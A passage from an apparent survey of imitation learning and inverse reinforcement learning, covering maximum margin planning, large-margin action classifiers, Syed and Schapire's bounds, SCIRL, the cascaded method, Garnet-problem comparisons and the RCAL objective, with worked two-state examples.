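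Maximum margin planning makes a weaker assumption than Abbeel and Ng's method, because the teacher need not be maximising any reward in the learner's model. The aim is to reproduce the teacher's behaviour on maps the teacher has never seen. In one test on satellite images, a planner trained on an example route along a road planned routes along roads in a different area, and one trained on a route through trees planned routes through trees there.

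The same experiments included an early version of the action-by-action approach. Using laser scans from a helicopter, Ratliff and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next move from local features and the distance and direction of the goal. It typically got 70–85% of the moves right, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly, much worse than those from maximum margin planning. Ratliff and colleagues later explained that this approach generally requires the features of the present state to contain everything relevant about a move's long-term consequences, so the engineer has to do much of the work that a planner would otherwise do.

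### Scoring one action at a time

In some tasks, looking one step ahead is enough. Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa (2007), in *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*, studied two of them, choosing where a four-legged robot should put its foot next and choosing how a robotic hand should grasp an object. They treated both as classification and trained a function $q(s,a)$ that scores each action. The robot takes the action with the highest score. For $N$ recorded pairs of a state $s_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$, the large-margin loss is

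$$J(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_{a}\,\big[\,q(s_i,a) + l(s_i,a)\,\big] - q(s_i,a_i)\Big).$$

The margin $l(s_i,a)$ is zero for the expert's action and positive for every other action. Each term is at least zero because the maximum includes the expert's action. It is exactly zero when the expert's action scores higher than every other action by at least the other action's margin.

Without the margin, a function that gives every action the same score has a loss of zero, even though it provides no basis for choosing an action. A margin of 1 for every wrong action raises that loss to 1. The margin also helps on data outside the training set. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) compared three versions of the loss on handwriting recognition, with 600 training examples and 5,500 test examples. The version without a margin overfitted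 very quickly. A version with the same margin for every wrong answer did better, and one with larger margins for worse answers did best.

Margins of different sizes are especially useful when many actions are similar. The footstep task offers 961 positions in a 31 by 31 grid. A foothold one cell away from the operator's choice is almost as good, so it should be penalised less than one on the far side of the grid. The margin is $1 - \exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the operator's foothold and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the margin grows. The grasping task has 2,496 hand positions. Its margin adds up the distances between corresponding fingertips in the two grasps, using the pairing of fingers that gives the smallest total. Two hand settings with different parameters therefore count as the same grasp if they put fingers in the same places.

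The method does not use rewards, transition probabilities or a planner. It needs a finite set of actions, or at least a quick way to find the action with the largest score plus margin. Ratliff and colleagues tried every action. The method works best when the expert nearly always takes the same action in the same state, because the loss pushes one action's score clearly above the others in each state.

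### Raising one score and lowering another

The loss has corners where the maximum switches from one action to another, so it has no gradient there. It is convex, however, and a subgradient, which is the slope of any straight line that touches the loss at the current point and stays below it elsewhere, does the same job. Let $a_i^*$ be the rival in state $s_i$, the action with the largest $q(s_i,a) + l(s_i,a)$. A subgradient of $J$ is then

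$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\delta_{(s_i,a_i^*)} - \delta_{(s_i,a_i)}\big),$$

where $\delta_{(s,a)}$ is 1 for that state and action and 0 for all others. A step in the opposite direction raises the score of the expert's action and lowers the score of the rival by the same amount. If the expert's action already wins by the full margin, the two terms cancel and the scores stay where they are.

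Suppose the log from the two-state world contains one pair from each state, move in A and stay in B, and the margin for the other action is 1. All action values start at zero, so the rival action is stay in A and move in B. One step of size 1 raises the values of the expert's actions to 0.5 and lowers the others to −0.5. The gap in both states now equals the margin of 1, so the loss is zero and training stops.

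A table of scores changes only in the recorded states, which is useless for a robot on new terrain. Boosting, a technique that adds up many simple models, spreads each change to similar states and actions:

1. Start with a score of zero for every action.
2. In each recorded state, find the rival under the current scores.
3. Label the features of the expert's action +1 and those of the rival −1.
4. Train an ordinary classifier or regression model $h$ on these labels.
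5. Add a small multiple of $h$ to $q$, and return to step 2.

After $T$ rounds, the score is a weighted sum of $T$ models. Each model can be a nonlinear function of the raw inputs, so the designer does not have to guess which features will combine linearly into a good score. Piot and colleagues use classification trees for $h$ and regard them as features that the algorithm finds by itself.

Boosting can greatly improve maximum margin planning. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) first combined the two in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. In one test, the learner's inputs were a grey aerial photograph and five blurred copies of it. A weighted sum of these images was nearly useless as a cost function, and the planner drew almost straight lines to the goal. With boosting, the first feature the algorithm found was roughly a road detector, and the routes were much closer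 to the teacher's. A second test used 301 examples of a person driving a robot off road. Starting from hand-designed features, boosting needed only a few rounds to beat a cost function that engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing.

Boosting is still limited by which states and actions have labels. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the classifiers in the boosted planner use only the example path and the current best path, and not the rest of the state space. Similarly, the action classifier has labels for only the expert's action and one rival in each recorded state.

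For the footstep task, an operator drove Boston Dynamics' LittleDog robot across rough ground by remote control. The inputs were distances between the candidate foothold and the current feet, a measure of how stable the robot would be, and the terrain height at several levels of blurring. The learned scores favoured steps that were within reach, went forward and landed in small hollows, as the operator's steps did. For the grasping task, a trainer chose 27 grasps of animal-shaped objects in simulation, and the learner predicted each one after training on the other 26. Most predictions looked sensible, but a few grasps were unstable. The learner also picked up a shark by its fins. People avoid this because fins bend, but none of the inputs described flexibility. Boosting removes the need to choose how inputs combine, but the designer still has to choose the inputs.

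Ratliff and colleagues present these results as pictures of predicted steps and grasps, which show that the method can produce plausible actions but not how often a robot would fall or drop something. The researchers saw the grasp predictor mainly as a starting point, close enough to a good policy that reinforcement learning could then reach one.

### From classification errors to lost reward

When every wrong action has a margin of 1, each recorded state where the learner prefers a different action adds at least $1/N$ to the loss, so the loss is at least the learner's error rate on the log. But a low error rate on the expert's states might not be enough, because errors can compound once the learner strays from those states. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011) describes this as violating the usual statistical assumption that observations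 are independent of earlier predictions.

Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, worked out how much reward a learner can lose through such mistakes. Their results cover undiscounted tasks of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and $R_{\max}$ in each state. The learner follows a deterministic policy and, at every time step, picks a different action from the expert with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert reaches.

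The argument is simplest for a deterministic expert. The chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point in the task is at most $\varepsilon H$, the sum of the chances at each step. After departing, the learner can lose at most the whole return, $H R_{\max}$, so the expected loss is at most $\varepsilon H^2 R_{\max}$.

An expert that sometimes randomises is harder to copy. Syed and Schapire set a threshold $\varepsilon_1$ and call a state good if the expert takes the learner's action there with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_1$. Bad states make up at most a share $\varepsilon/\varepsilon_1$ of the expert's states at each step, and they cost at most $(\varepsilon/\varepsilon_1) H^2 R_{\max}$. The remaining disagreements in good states cost at most $\varepsilon_1 H^2 R_{\max}$. The total is smallest at $\varepsilon_1 = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which gives a guarantee for any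 expert:

$$V(\text{learner}) \;\ge\; V(\text{expert}) - 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2 R_{\max}.$$

Here $V$ is the expected total reward of a policy. With this bound, halving the possible loss means cutting the error rate to a quarter. The second result replaces $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with $\varepsilon$ if the expert is close to optimal:

$$V(\text{learner}) \;\ge\; V(\text{expert}) - \big(4\varepsilon H^3 R_{\max} + \Delta\big),$$

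where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy. The reason is that an optimal expert can only randomise between actions that are equally good. If it flips a coin between two of them, a deterministic learner disagrees with it half the time but loses nothing. Syed and Schapire conclude that good experts are easier to imitate, in the sense that a learner needs fewer demonstrations for the same guarantee.

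All these bounds are useful only when the learner makes very few mistakes. In a task of ten steps with $R_{\max} = 1$, the largest possible return is 10. If the learner makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, the general bound allows a loss of 2, the bound for near-optimal experts allows $0.4 + \Delta$, and the bound for deterministic experts allows only 0.01. At one mistake in 100, the first two bounds exceed 10 and guarantee nothing, while the third still limits the loss to 1. The next-move classifier in the helicopter experiment was wrong at least 15% of the time, and at that rate even the third bound guarantees nothing for routes of seven steps or more.

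Still, these guarantees apply to any reward that depends on the state, whereas Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. They also do not require the planning step. A classifier with a very low error rate on the expert's states performs nearly as well as the expert, even though it does not estimate the expert's reward.

### The scores as action values

Scores can produce good performance and still be poor estimates of $Q^*$. The table shows the large-margin loss for three sets of scores in the two-state world, with a margin of 1 and one recorded pair from each state.

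| Scores | In A: move / stay | In B: stay / move | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the expert's action, 0 for the other | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True $Q^*$ | 1 / 0.5 | 2 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True $Q^*$ after doubling the reward | 2 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true action values have a higher loss than scores that only mark the expert's choices. Staying in A for one step lowers the agent's return by only 0.5, but the loss requires a margin of 1. Training that starts at the true values therefore moves away from them. A step of size 0.5 changes the scores in A to 1.25 for moving and 0.25 for staying, which brings the loss to zero. By the inverse Bellman equation, the implied reward for moving from A is then 0.25 instead of 0.

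Doubling the reward removes the loss of 0.25 without changing the task, so that loss reflects only the reward's units. A bigger problem is that the first and third rows of the table both fit perfectly but imply different rewards. The first implies only the reward for copying the expert, so it describes the policy rather than the task. The third does describe the task, with a reward of 2 for staying in B and nothing for anything else. The learner cannot tell from the log which to prefer.

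This happens because $J$ compares scores only within a state. Adding 100 to both scores in B leaves the loss unchanged. In a true action-value function, that change would make B far more valuable, so the value of moving there from A would also have to rise. Shuffling the recorded pairs or deleting every next state also leaves the loss unchanged.

As in Ng and Russell's program, the size of the gaps between the actions' scores carries little information. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions in a state. With a margin of 1, the loss is smallest when the first action scores exactly 1 higher than the second, whether the expert takes the first action 60% or 99% of the time.

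The log contains no ranking of the actions that the expert never takes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, written in 2011, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) prove a similar point about rewards. In their example, the expert always takes the first of three actions, and a reward that treats the other two as equal explains its behaviour perfectly, even though one of them is far worse under the true reward. They also built a 16-by-16 grid in which even rows are better than odd rows but the optimal policy does not reveal this. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did not recover the difference, and maximum margin planning gave similar results. Castro and colleagues recovered the preference for even rows by adding demonstrations from worse agents, ranked by how well they did.

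## Classifiers built from expert feature expectations, and whether a reward is worth estimating (2012–2013)

The large-margin loss compares scores only within a state, so it does not connect an action's score to the value of the state the action leads to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) made that connection by changing the classifier's inputs. Its method, SCIRL, describes each action by what the expert would encounter after taking it. An ordinary classifier then learns to rank the expert's actions first, and its weights also define a reward.

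The group wanted to avoid the repeated planning in Abbeel and Ng's loop. In his thesis *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, Klein (2013) tested how much data that loop needs when the observer has only fixed records. The task was to balance a pole on a cart, given ten seconds of expert control and a varying amount of random control. He ran the loop with feature expectations estimated from the records, then with nearly exact ones from a simulator. As the random data grew, the two versions improved at the same rate, which suggests that planning was the bottleneck.

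### The expert's own action values

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = \theta\cdot\phi(s)$. Abbeel and Ng averaged the expert's future features from the start of a task. Klein and colleagues compute them separately for each state and first action:

$$\mu_E(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\text{then the expert's policy}\Big].$$

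Since the reward is linear in the features, the expert's action values are linear in these expectations, with the same weights:

$$Q^{E}(s,a) = \theta\cdot\mu_E(s,a).$$

SCIRL has three steps:

1. Estimate $\mu_E(s_i,a)$ for every recorded state $s_i$ and every available action $a$.
2. Train a classifier with the score $\theta\cdot\mu_E(s,a)$ to rank the expert's action first in each recorded state.
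3. Take the fitted $\theta$ as the weights of the reward, $R(s)=\theta\cdot\phi(s)$.

Any classifier with a linear score works. Klein and colleagues used the large-margin loss with a margin of 1 and a penalty on the squared length of $\theta$.

The score is the value of taking an action and then behaving like the expert, so it generally differs from $Q^*$. They are equal when the expert's action has the highest score in every state, which is Ng and Russell's condition for the expert to be optimal. SCIRL checks this condition only in the recorded states, using estimates, and adds a margin.

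The table gives these expectations for the two-state expert that goes to B and stays there, with one feature for each state. The last column shows what an observer who has only the expert's log would use, following a shortcut explained below.

| State and action | True $\mu_E$ (A, B) | Score with weights −1 and 1 | $\mu_E$ from the expert's log alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, move | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
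| A, stay | (1.5, 0.5) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| B, stay | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) |
| B, move | (0.5, 1.5) | 1 | (0, 1) |

With the true expectations, the expert's action scores higher than the other by half of $\theta_B-\theta_A$ in both states. The smallest-norm weights that give a gap of 1 are −1 for A and 1 for B, the same reward that Ng and Russell's program produced. SCIRL's scores must be the expert's action values under some reward on the states, so they can't only reward copying the expert, as the scores of a plain classifier trained on the same log could. If the effects of the two actions in A are swapped, an agent that plans with the SCIRL reward still goes to B.

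The restriction also means that SCIRL's classifier cannot fit some behaviour, such as that of the agent that always stays where it is. A plain classifier would fit this agent perfectly, but SCIRL's failure to fit it would show that no reward on these features makes the agent's choices strictly best.

### Estimating what the expert never tried

Each component of $\mu_E$ is the expert's action-value function with the corresponding feature as the reward. Estimating it therefore requires evaluating only one policy, which is easier than finding the best policy for an arbitrary reward. If the transition probabilities are known, the calculation is exact and takes about as much computation as evaluating the expert once. With a simulator and access to the expert's policy, the observer can try every action in each recorded state, follow the expert's policy from there, and average the discounted features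 over several runs.

Klein and colleagues also adapted least-squares temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating values from recorded transitions. The method uses the fact that $\mu_E(s,a)$ equals the present features plus $\gamma$ times the expectations at the next state and the expert's action there. One matrix inversion is enough to estimate the expectations for all the features. However, the records must include actions that the expert would not choose, and the observer must know what the expert would do in the next state.

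If the log contains only the expert's behaviour, the observer can still estimate $\mu_E$ for the expert's own actions by adding up the discounted features along the rest of the trajectory. The estimate is noisy when outcomes are random, and it is poor near the end of a trajectory. For every other action, Klein and colleagues multiply the estimate for the expert's action by $\gamma$, as if the wrong action only delayed the expert by one step. In his thesis, Klein compares this to a passenger briefly nudging the wheel of a driving-school car, after which the driver corrects the nudge and carries on. He warns that this shortcut will probably fail in tasks where a small mistake is irrecoverable.

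The shortcut also brings back some of the ambiguity that SCIRL was designed to reduce. The gap between the expert's action $a_E$ and any other action becomes $(1-\gamma)\,\theta\cdot\mu_E(s,a_E)$, so every recorded state just has to have a high enough value, regardless of what the other actions do. In the two-state world, the shortest weight vector with a margin of 1 now assigns 1 to both A and B, which is a constant reward that makes every policy optimal.

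The shortcut can still be useful in larger worlds, which usually have states that the expert avoids. With one feature per state, training adds weight only to states on the expert's recorded paths, and adds the most to those where the expert spends the most time. The resulting reward favours being where the expert tends to be. That can be a good guide on a motorway, where a competent driver soon leaves the verge, but it explains little about the driver's aims.

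### How near to optimal the expert is

Klein and colleagues proved a bound on how far the expert falls short of the best policy under the inferred reward $R$:

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^*_R(s)-V^{E}_R(s)\big] \le \frac{C_f}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar\varepsilon_Q + \frac{2\gamma\|R\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon\Big).$$

Here $V^*_R$ and $V^E_R$ are the state values of the best policy and the expert's policy, $\rho_E$ is the long-run distribution of the states the expert visits, $\|R\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute reward, and $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error rate. The term $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ is the average difference between the largest and smallest errors in the estimated action values within a state. An error that is the same for every action in a state doesn't matter because it leaves the order of the actions unchanged. The coefficient $C_f$ measures how much more often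 other policies could visit a state than the expert does. It is large if they can easily reach states that the expert almost never enters.

The proof starts from how much the expert could gain by changing one action and then returning to its usual policy. Switching to the classifier's action changes the value only in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states, and by at most $2\gamma\|R\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. Switching from the classifier's action to the best one gains at most $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ on average, because the classifier picks the action with the highest estimated value. Multiplying by $C_f/(1-\gamma)$ then converts the bound for single changes into a bound on the gain from changing the whole policy.

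The zero reward satisfies this bound trivially. Klein and colleagues reply that training is unlikely to produce it, because a classifier with zero weights would pick actions at random and make the most errors. If the feature expectations are exact and the classifier makes no errors, the expert's policy is the only optimal one under the inferred reward. When there are errors, the bound covers the expert's performance under the inferred reward, but not a learner's performance under the expert's true reward. The theory does not cover the shortcut.

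### Driving with a few hundred transitions

The main test was a motorway simulator with three lanes, a verge on each side and one other visible car. According to the thesis, the expert's reward, hidden from the learners, was 1 for driving at top speed, −0.5 for leaving the road and −1 for a collision. The 729 features each represented one combination of the two cars' positions and the driver's speed, so they did not indicate that a collision was bad. SCIRL received between 9 and 400 expert transitions and used the shortcut for untried actions. Klein and colleagues repeated each test 50 times and measured performance as the average value over all states, including those the expert rarely visits.

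With about 100 transitions, SCIRL matched Abbeel and Ng's projection method, which had the full model of the simulator, and both performed nearly as well as the expert. A single SCIRL run with 400 transitions was about a hundred times faster than 70 rounds of the projection method. A plain classifier with 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL with about ten.

The comparison with the classifier is uneven. SCIRL's policy came from solving the MDP for the learned reward with the simulator's transition probabilities, which the classifier did not use. Because the features represented each state as unrelated to the others, the classifier also could not generalise to states outside the log. The experiment supports learning a reward when a model is available for planning, but it does not show that SCIRL gets a better policy than a classifier from the log alone.

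Klein's thesis adds the mountain-car task, where a car must back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The demonstrations left out the quarter of the state space where the car is near the goal but rolling away from it. With 30 or more expert transitions, SCIRL did better than both a support vector machine and relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning (described below). Turning the reward into a policy again required extra data, in this case 1,000 short random trajectories.

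### From scores to rewards by regression

SCIRL needs a linear score and an estimate of the feature expectations. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, dropped both requirements. Their cascaded method starts with any classifier that scores actions, and applies the inverse Bellman equation afterwards:

1. Train the classifier on the expert's states and actions to get a score function $q(s,a)$.
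2. For every recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, compute $\hat r = q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')$.
3. Train a regression model to predict $\hat r$ from $s$ and $a$, and use its predictions as the reward.

Each $\hat r$ is a one-sample estimate of the implied reward. The regression averages out the randomness of the next state and extends the reward to unrecorded states and actions. The transitions in step 2 can come from any source, but they should include actions that the expert avoids. If the observer has only the expert's transitions, the regression could assign any reward to the avoided actions, even a higher one than it assigns to the expert's. Klein and colleagues therefore add artificial examples in which every other action in a recorded state earns 1 less than the smallest $\hat r$ in the data.

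The scores $q$ are the optimal action values for the reward they imply, so an agent that plans with exactly that reward in the same environment recovers the classifier's policy. If the regression is accurate, the method therefore reproduces the classifier. Any improvement must come from places where the regression departs from the implied reward, through the made-up examples or its predictions for unrecorded states. If the scores only mark the expert's choices, the resulting reward is still a reward for copying the expert.

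The cascaded method has a bound similar to SCIRL's, but with the regression error in place of the error in the feature expectations. Klein considers the regression error easier to control because it is an ordinary supervised-learning error. On the motorway, the cascaded method beat SCIRL by a small but statistically significant amount with 49 or more transitions. On the mountain car, it was clearly better with 10 transitions, and the two were about equal with more. In both tests, it used only expert transitions and the made-up examples to find its reward.

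Geist (2016), in *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine*, places the two methods in one framework, which later appeared in *Bridging the Gap*. A "set-policy" lists, for each state, the actions an agent takes with nonzero probability. An exact solution to the inverse problem is a reward whose optimal actions match the expert's set in every state. A relaxed version accepts a reward whose optimal actions all belong to that set. The zero reward makes every action optimal, so it fails both tests whenever the expert avoids some action. The cascaded method searches for suitable scores and then converts them to a reward, whereas SCIRL searches for a reward whose action values are suitable scores.

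### Why the theory favours classification

Both methods end with a reward, and a user who wants a policy still has to solve an MDP. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked whether that detour is worthwhile, given that a classifier produces a policy directly. They proved that for any reward $R$, including the expert's true one,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}\big[V^{E}_R(s)-V^{C}_R(s)\big] \le \frac{2\,C\,\|R\|_\infty\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

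where $V^C_R$ is the value of the classifier's policy, $\nu$ is the distribution of the states in the log and $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the expert on such states. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. A single disagreement costs at most $2\|R\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, and the chance of one arises at every step, which adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The coefficient $C$ allows for the expert's later states being distributed differently from those in the log. It equals 1 if the log follows the expert's long-run distribution.

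This extends Syed and Schapire's analysis to discounted tasks with no fixed end. With $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of their number of steps, the new bound is tighter than their general one, which has $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. It is also tighter than their bound for near-optimal experts by a factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$.

SCIRL's bound depends on $1-\gamma$ in the same way, but it also includes the error in the feature expectations, and its coefficient $C_f$ may be well above 1 even with ideal data. Piot and colleagues conclude that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

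That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because one bound limits what a classifier loses under any reward, while the other limits the expert's shortfall under SCIRL's own reward. Geist also points out that the bounds may not be tight and that they ignore any structure in the reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, $C=1$ and one error in a hundred decisions, the bound for classification is 200, which guarantees nothing because the values of two policies can never differ by more than that.

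### A hundred random decision problems

Since the theory could not settle the question, Piot and colleagues ran experiments on Garnet problems, which are randomly generated MDPs. For each state and action, the generator picks a few possible next states at random. It then cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at random points and uses the lengths of the pieces as the transition probabilities. The study used 100 problems, each with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and 2 to 5 possible next states per action. The discount factor was 0.99, and an exact solver computed the expert's policy from the true reward.

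The researchers compared three learners:

- The classifier minimised the large-margin loss over a table with one score for each state and action.
- SCIRL used the same version as in the driving test, including the shortcut.
- Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Boularias, Kober and Peters introduced in 2011, looks for a distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's feature expectations while staying as close as possible to that of a random policy. It reweights recorded random trajectories instead of solving an MDP in each round.

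Every learner received one expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps, and the relative entropy method also received 500 random transitions. For each trajectory length, the researchers drew 100 data sets per problem and calculated the share of the expert's value that each learner lost, averaged over all states.

The result depended on the kind of reward the expert was maximising. When every state–action pair had its own reward, drawn at random from a normal distribution, the classifier did best as the data grew. When at most 2% of the pairs had a reward, the two reward-based methods did better, and the classifier did worst with short trajectories. When the reward depended only on the state, the reward-based methods improved further and the classifier got worse.

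Piot and colleagues suggest that dense rewards make planning less important. If every action brings an immediate reward, that reward makes up much of the action's value, and an agent that makes a mistake soon finds other rewards of a similar size. A learner would also need a lot of data to estimate hundreds of unrelated rewards. If the reward depends only on the state, an action matters only because of the states it leads to, and one wrong choice can put the agent on a bad path. This explanation is plausible, but they say they have no proof of it.

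The solver that turned inferred rewards into policies had the exact transition probabilities, as in the driving test. Part of the advantage of the reward-based methods may therefore come from this extra knowledge, which lets an agent work out how to return from an unfamiliar state to a rewarding one. The classifier's score table has no useful entries for unfamiliar states.

### Changing the transition probabilities

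In the other half of the study, Piot and colleagues changed each problem after the learners had seen the expert. They made 50 changes per problem, each keeping the possible next states for every action but altering their probabilities. The classifier kept its old policy, while the reward-based methods used their old reward to solve the altered problem. The benchmark was an expert who knew the true reward and planned again for the altered problem.

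The researchers also tested the original expert's exact policy in the altered problems, which shows the best that perfect copying could achieve. The table summarises both halves of the study.

| True reward | Original probabilities | Changed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random for every state and action | Classifier best with more data | Classifier best; the expert's old policy loses little |
| Zero for at least 98% of state–action pairs | Reward-based methods better | With enough data, reward-based methods beat the expert's old policy |
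| Random for each state, same for all actions | Reward-based methods better still | Reward-based methods beat the old policy with less data |

The results for sparse and state-only rewards are the study's strongest evidence for estimating a reward. A better classifier could not remove the difference in performance, because even a perfect copy of the expert's policy did worse. An agent that picks the action with the highest old value has the same limit, as in the two-state world with swapped actions, unless it first extracts a reward from its old values and plans again.

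Garnet problems suit this kind of comparison because the true reward is available for scoring, using hundreds of problems makes the result less likely to depend on one lucky example, and tabular representations remove the influence of hand-picked features. Researchers can also vary one property of the reward while keeping everything else fixed, which is how the study found that the kind of reward matters more than the bounds suggest.

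The Garnet results are a poor guide to how large the advantage would be elsewhere. Neighbouring states in a real task usually have something in common, which lets a classifier generalise, whereas the states of a Garnet problem are unrelated. The maximum number of successors per state ranges from 10 to 50, in problems with at most 100 states, so an agent can usually recover from a mistake within a few steps. This fits SCIRL's assumption that a wrong action only causes a delay. The experts were exactly optimal, unlike people, and the planner always had a perfect model. With a learned model or a small batch of records, planning errors could cancel the benefit of having a reward.

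*Bridging the Gap* reports that, in later experiments, methods based on set-policies outperformed both standard imitation and methods that match the expert's trajectories. In 2014, Piot and colleagues from the same group added a penalty on the implied reward to the large-margin loss, to use the dynamics without the planning step.

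## Adding the Bellman equation to the large-margin loss (2014–2017)

Most logs record the state that follows each action, but the large-margin loss does not use it. Among earlier methods that gave a classifier this information, one that Melo and Lopes published in 2010 needed the full transition probabilities, and others needed an expert to answer questions about states missing from the demonstrations. Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning (RCAL), which Piot and colleagues introduced in 2014, needs only a fixed batch of transitions. It keeps the large-margin loss and adds a penalty on the reward that the scores imply.

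### Penalising the implied reward

The learner has $N_E$ expert transitions and a larger batch of $N_P$ transitions. The larger batch contains the expert's transitions and any others the observer can get, such as records of random behaviour. For each transition in it, from $s_j$ to $s'_j$ under action $a_j$, RCAL uses the same one-sample estimate of the implied reward as the cascaded method:

$$\hat R_q(j) = q(s_j,a_j) - \gamma \max_{a} q(s'_j,a).$$

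RCAL minimises the large-margin loss $J(q)$ plus $\lambda$ times the average absolute size of these estimates:

$$J_W(q) = J(q) + \frac{\lambda}{N_P}\sum_{j=1}^{N_P}\big|\hat R_q(j)\big|.$$

$J$ uses only the expert's transitions, because only these show which action to prefer. The penalty can also use transitions from other agents, because it relates the scores in one state to those in the next. With $\lambda = 0$, the method is the plain large-margin classifier.

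The penalty is based on the assumption that the expert's reward is sparse, meaning zero for most states and actions. Where the reward is zero, an action is worth the discounted value of the state it leads to. Each recorded transition therefore gives an approximate equation between two scores, a constraint that the large-margin loss lacks. In the two-state world, adding 100 to both scores in B leaves $J$ unchanged. But it raises the implied reward by 50 for staying in B and by 100 for leaving, and lowers it by 50 for moving there from A, so the penalty becomes very large.

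Piot and colleagues chose a sparse reward because of their earlier experiments. In their 2013 comparison on random decision problems, a classifier did well when every action had its own reward and badly when few actions did. RCAL adds information about the dynamics for the cases where the classifier was weak. Some kind of penalty is also useful statistically, because many score functions fit a small log perfectly but generalise poorly. Restricting the search to those with small implied rewards makes the result depend less on which transitions happen to be in the log.

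### When outcomes are random

Each $\hat R_q(j)$ equals the implied reward on average, but its average absolute value can exceed the absolute value of that reward. Suppose an action earns no reward and leads to a state worth 0 nine times in ten and to a crash worth −10 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the action's true value is −0.5. If the learner assigns it that value, the implied reward is exactly zero. The sampled estimates are −0.5 after a safe outcome and 4.5 after a crash, so their average absolute value is 0.9.

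Piot and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that this error is always in the same direction. With enough data, the sampled penalty is at least as large as the average absolute implied reward, so scores with a small penalty also have small implied rewards. They present this as reassurance that the penalty works as intended, and it is sufficient for that purpose.

The stricter penalty can still distort the scores. In the crash example, raising the action's score from −0.5 to 0 lowers the average penalty from 0.9 to 0.5, even though it raises the implied reward from 0 to 0.5. The average penalty is lowest when the score equals the median of the discounted next values, and a crash that happens one time in ten doesn't change that median. The demonstrations may correct this if they show the expert avoiding the action, but the penalty still favours the higher score.

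### The objective on the two-state world

In the two-state world, each action has only one possible outcome, so the sampled penalty equals the true one. Suppose the expert's log contains one move from A and one stay in B, and the larger batch contains each of the four possible transitions once. The table gives the objective for four sets of scores, with a margin of 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Scores | In A: move / stay | In B: stay / move | Large-margin loss | Average absolute implied reward | Objective |
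|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True $Q^*$ | 1 / 0.5 | 2 / 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 1 for the expert's action, 0 for the other | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Twice $Q^*$ | 2 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Lowest possible objective | 2/3 / −1/3 | 4/3 / 1/3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.033 |

The true action values have the smallest implied reward of the four but the worst objective, because their gap in A is only half the margin. Doubling them makes the gap equal to the margin. The doubled values imply a single reward of 2, while the scores that only mark the expert's choices imply four rewards of 0.5 or −0.5. The two sets tie because the penalty adds up the sizes of the rewards, regardless of how many there are.

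The best scores imply a reward of 2/3 for staying in B, −2/3 for staying in A, and 0 for both moves. A reward for staying in B would have to be 2 to produce a gap of 1 in A by itself, since waiting one step in A reduces the agent's return by only half that reward. The penalty is lower with a smaller reward for staying in B and a negative reward for staying in A. It therefore leads to a simpler reward than the one for copying the expert, with two non-zero entries instead of four, but the negative reward for staying in A was not part of the expert's own reward.

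The result depends on $\lambda$, as it did in Ng and Russell's linear program. Giving every action a score of zero reduces the penalty to zero and leaves a large-margin loss of 1. If $\lambda$ were above 3, these useless scores would have a lower total loss than any of the four rows in the table.

It also depends on having transitions that the expert would not have produced. If the larger batch contains only the expert's two transitions, a score of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for the others satisfies the margin and gives every recorded transition an implied reward of zero. The objective is then zero, its minimum. The same scores would minimise the objective in any environment with a deterministic expert, and the reward they imply is −1 for departing from the expert and 0 otherwise. With expert data alone, the penalty therefore cannot rule out a reward for simply copying the expert.

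### Minimising it with boosted trees

The large-margin loss is convex, so a learner that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. Adding the penalty breaks this convexity because the penalty subtracts a maximum inside an absolute value. Suppose an action with a score of 0.5 leads to a state with two actions, and let $\gamma = 0.5$. The implied reward is 0 whether the next scores are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, but it is 0.25 at the midpoint, where both scores are 0.5. The penalty is therefore higher at the midpoint than at both ends, which is impossible for a convex function.

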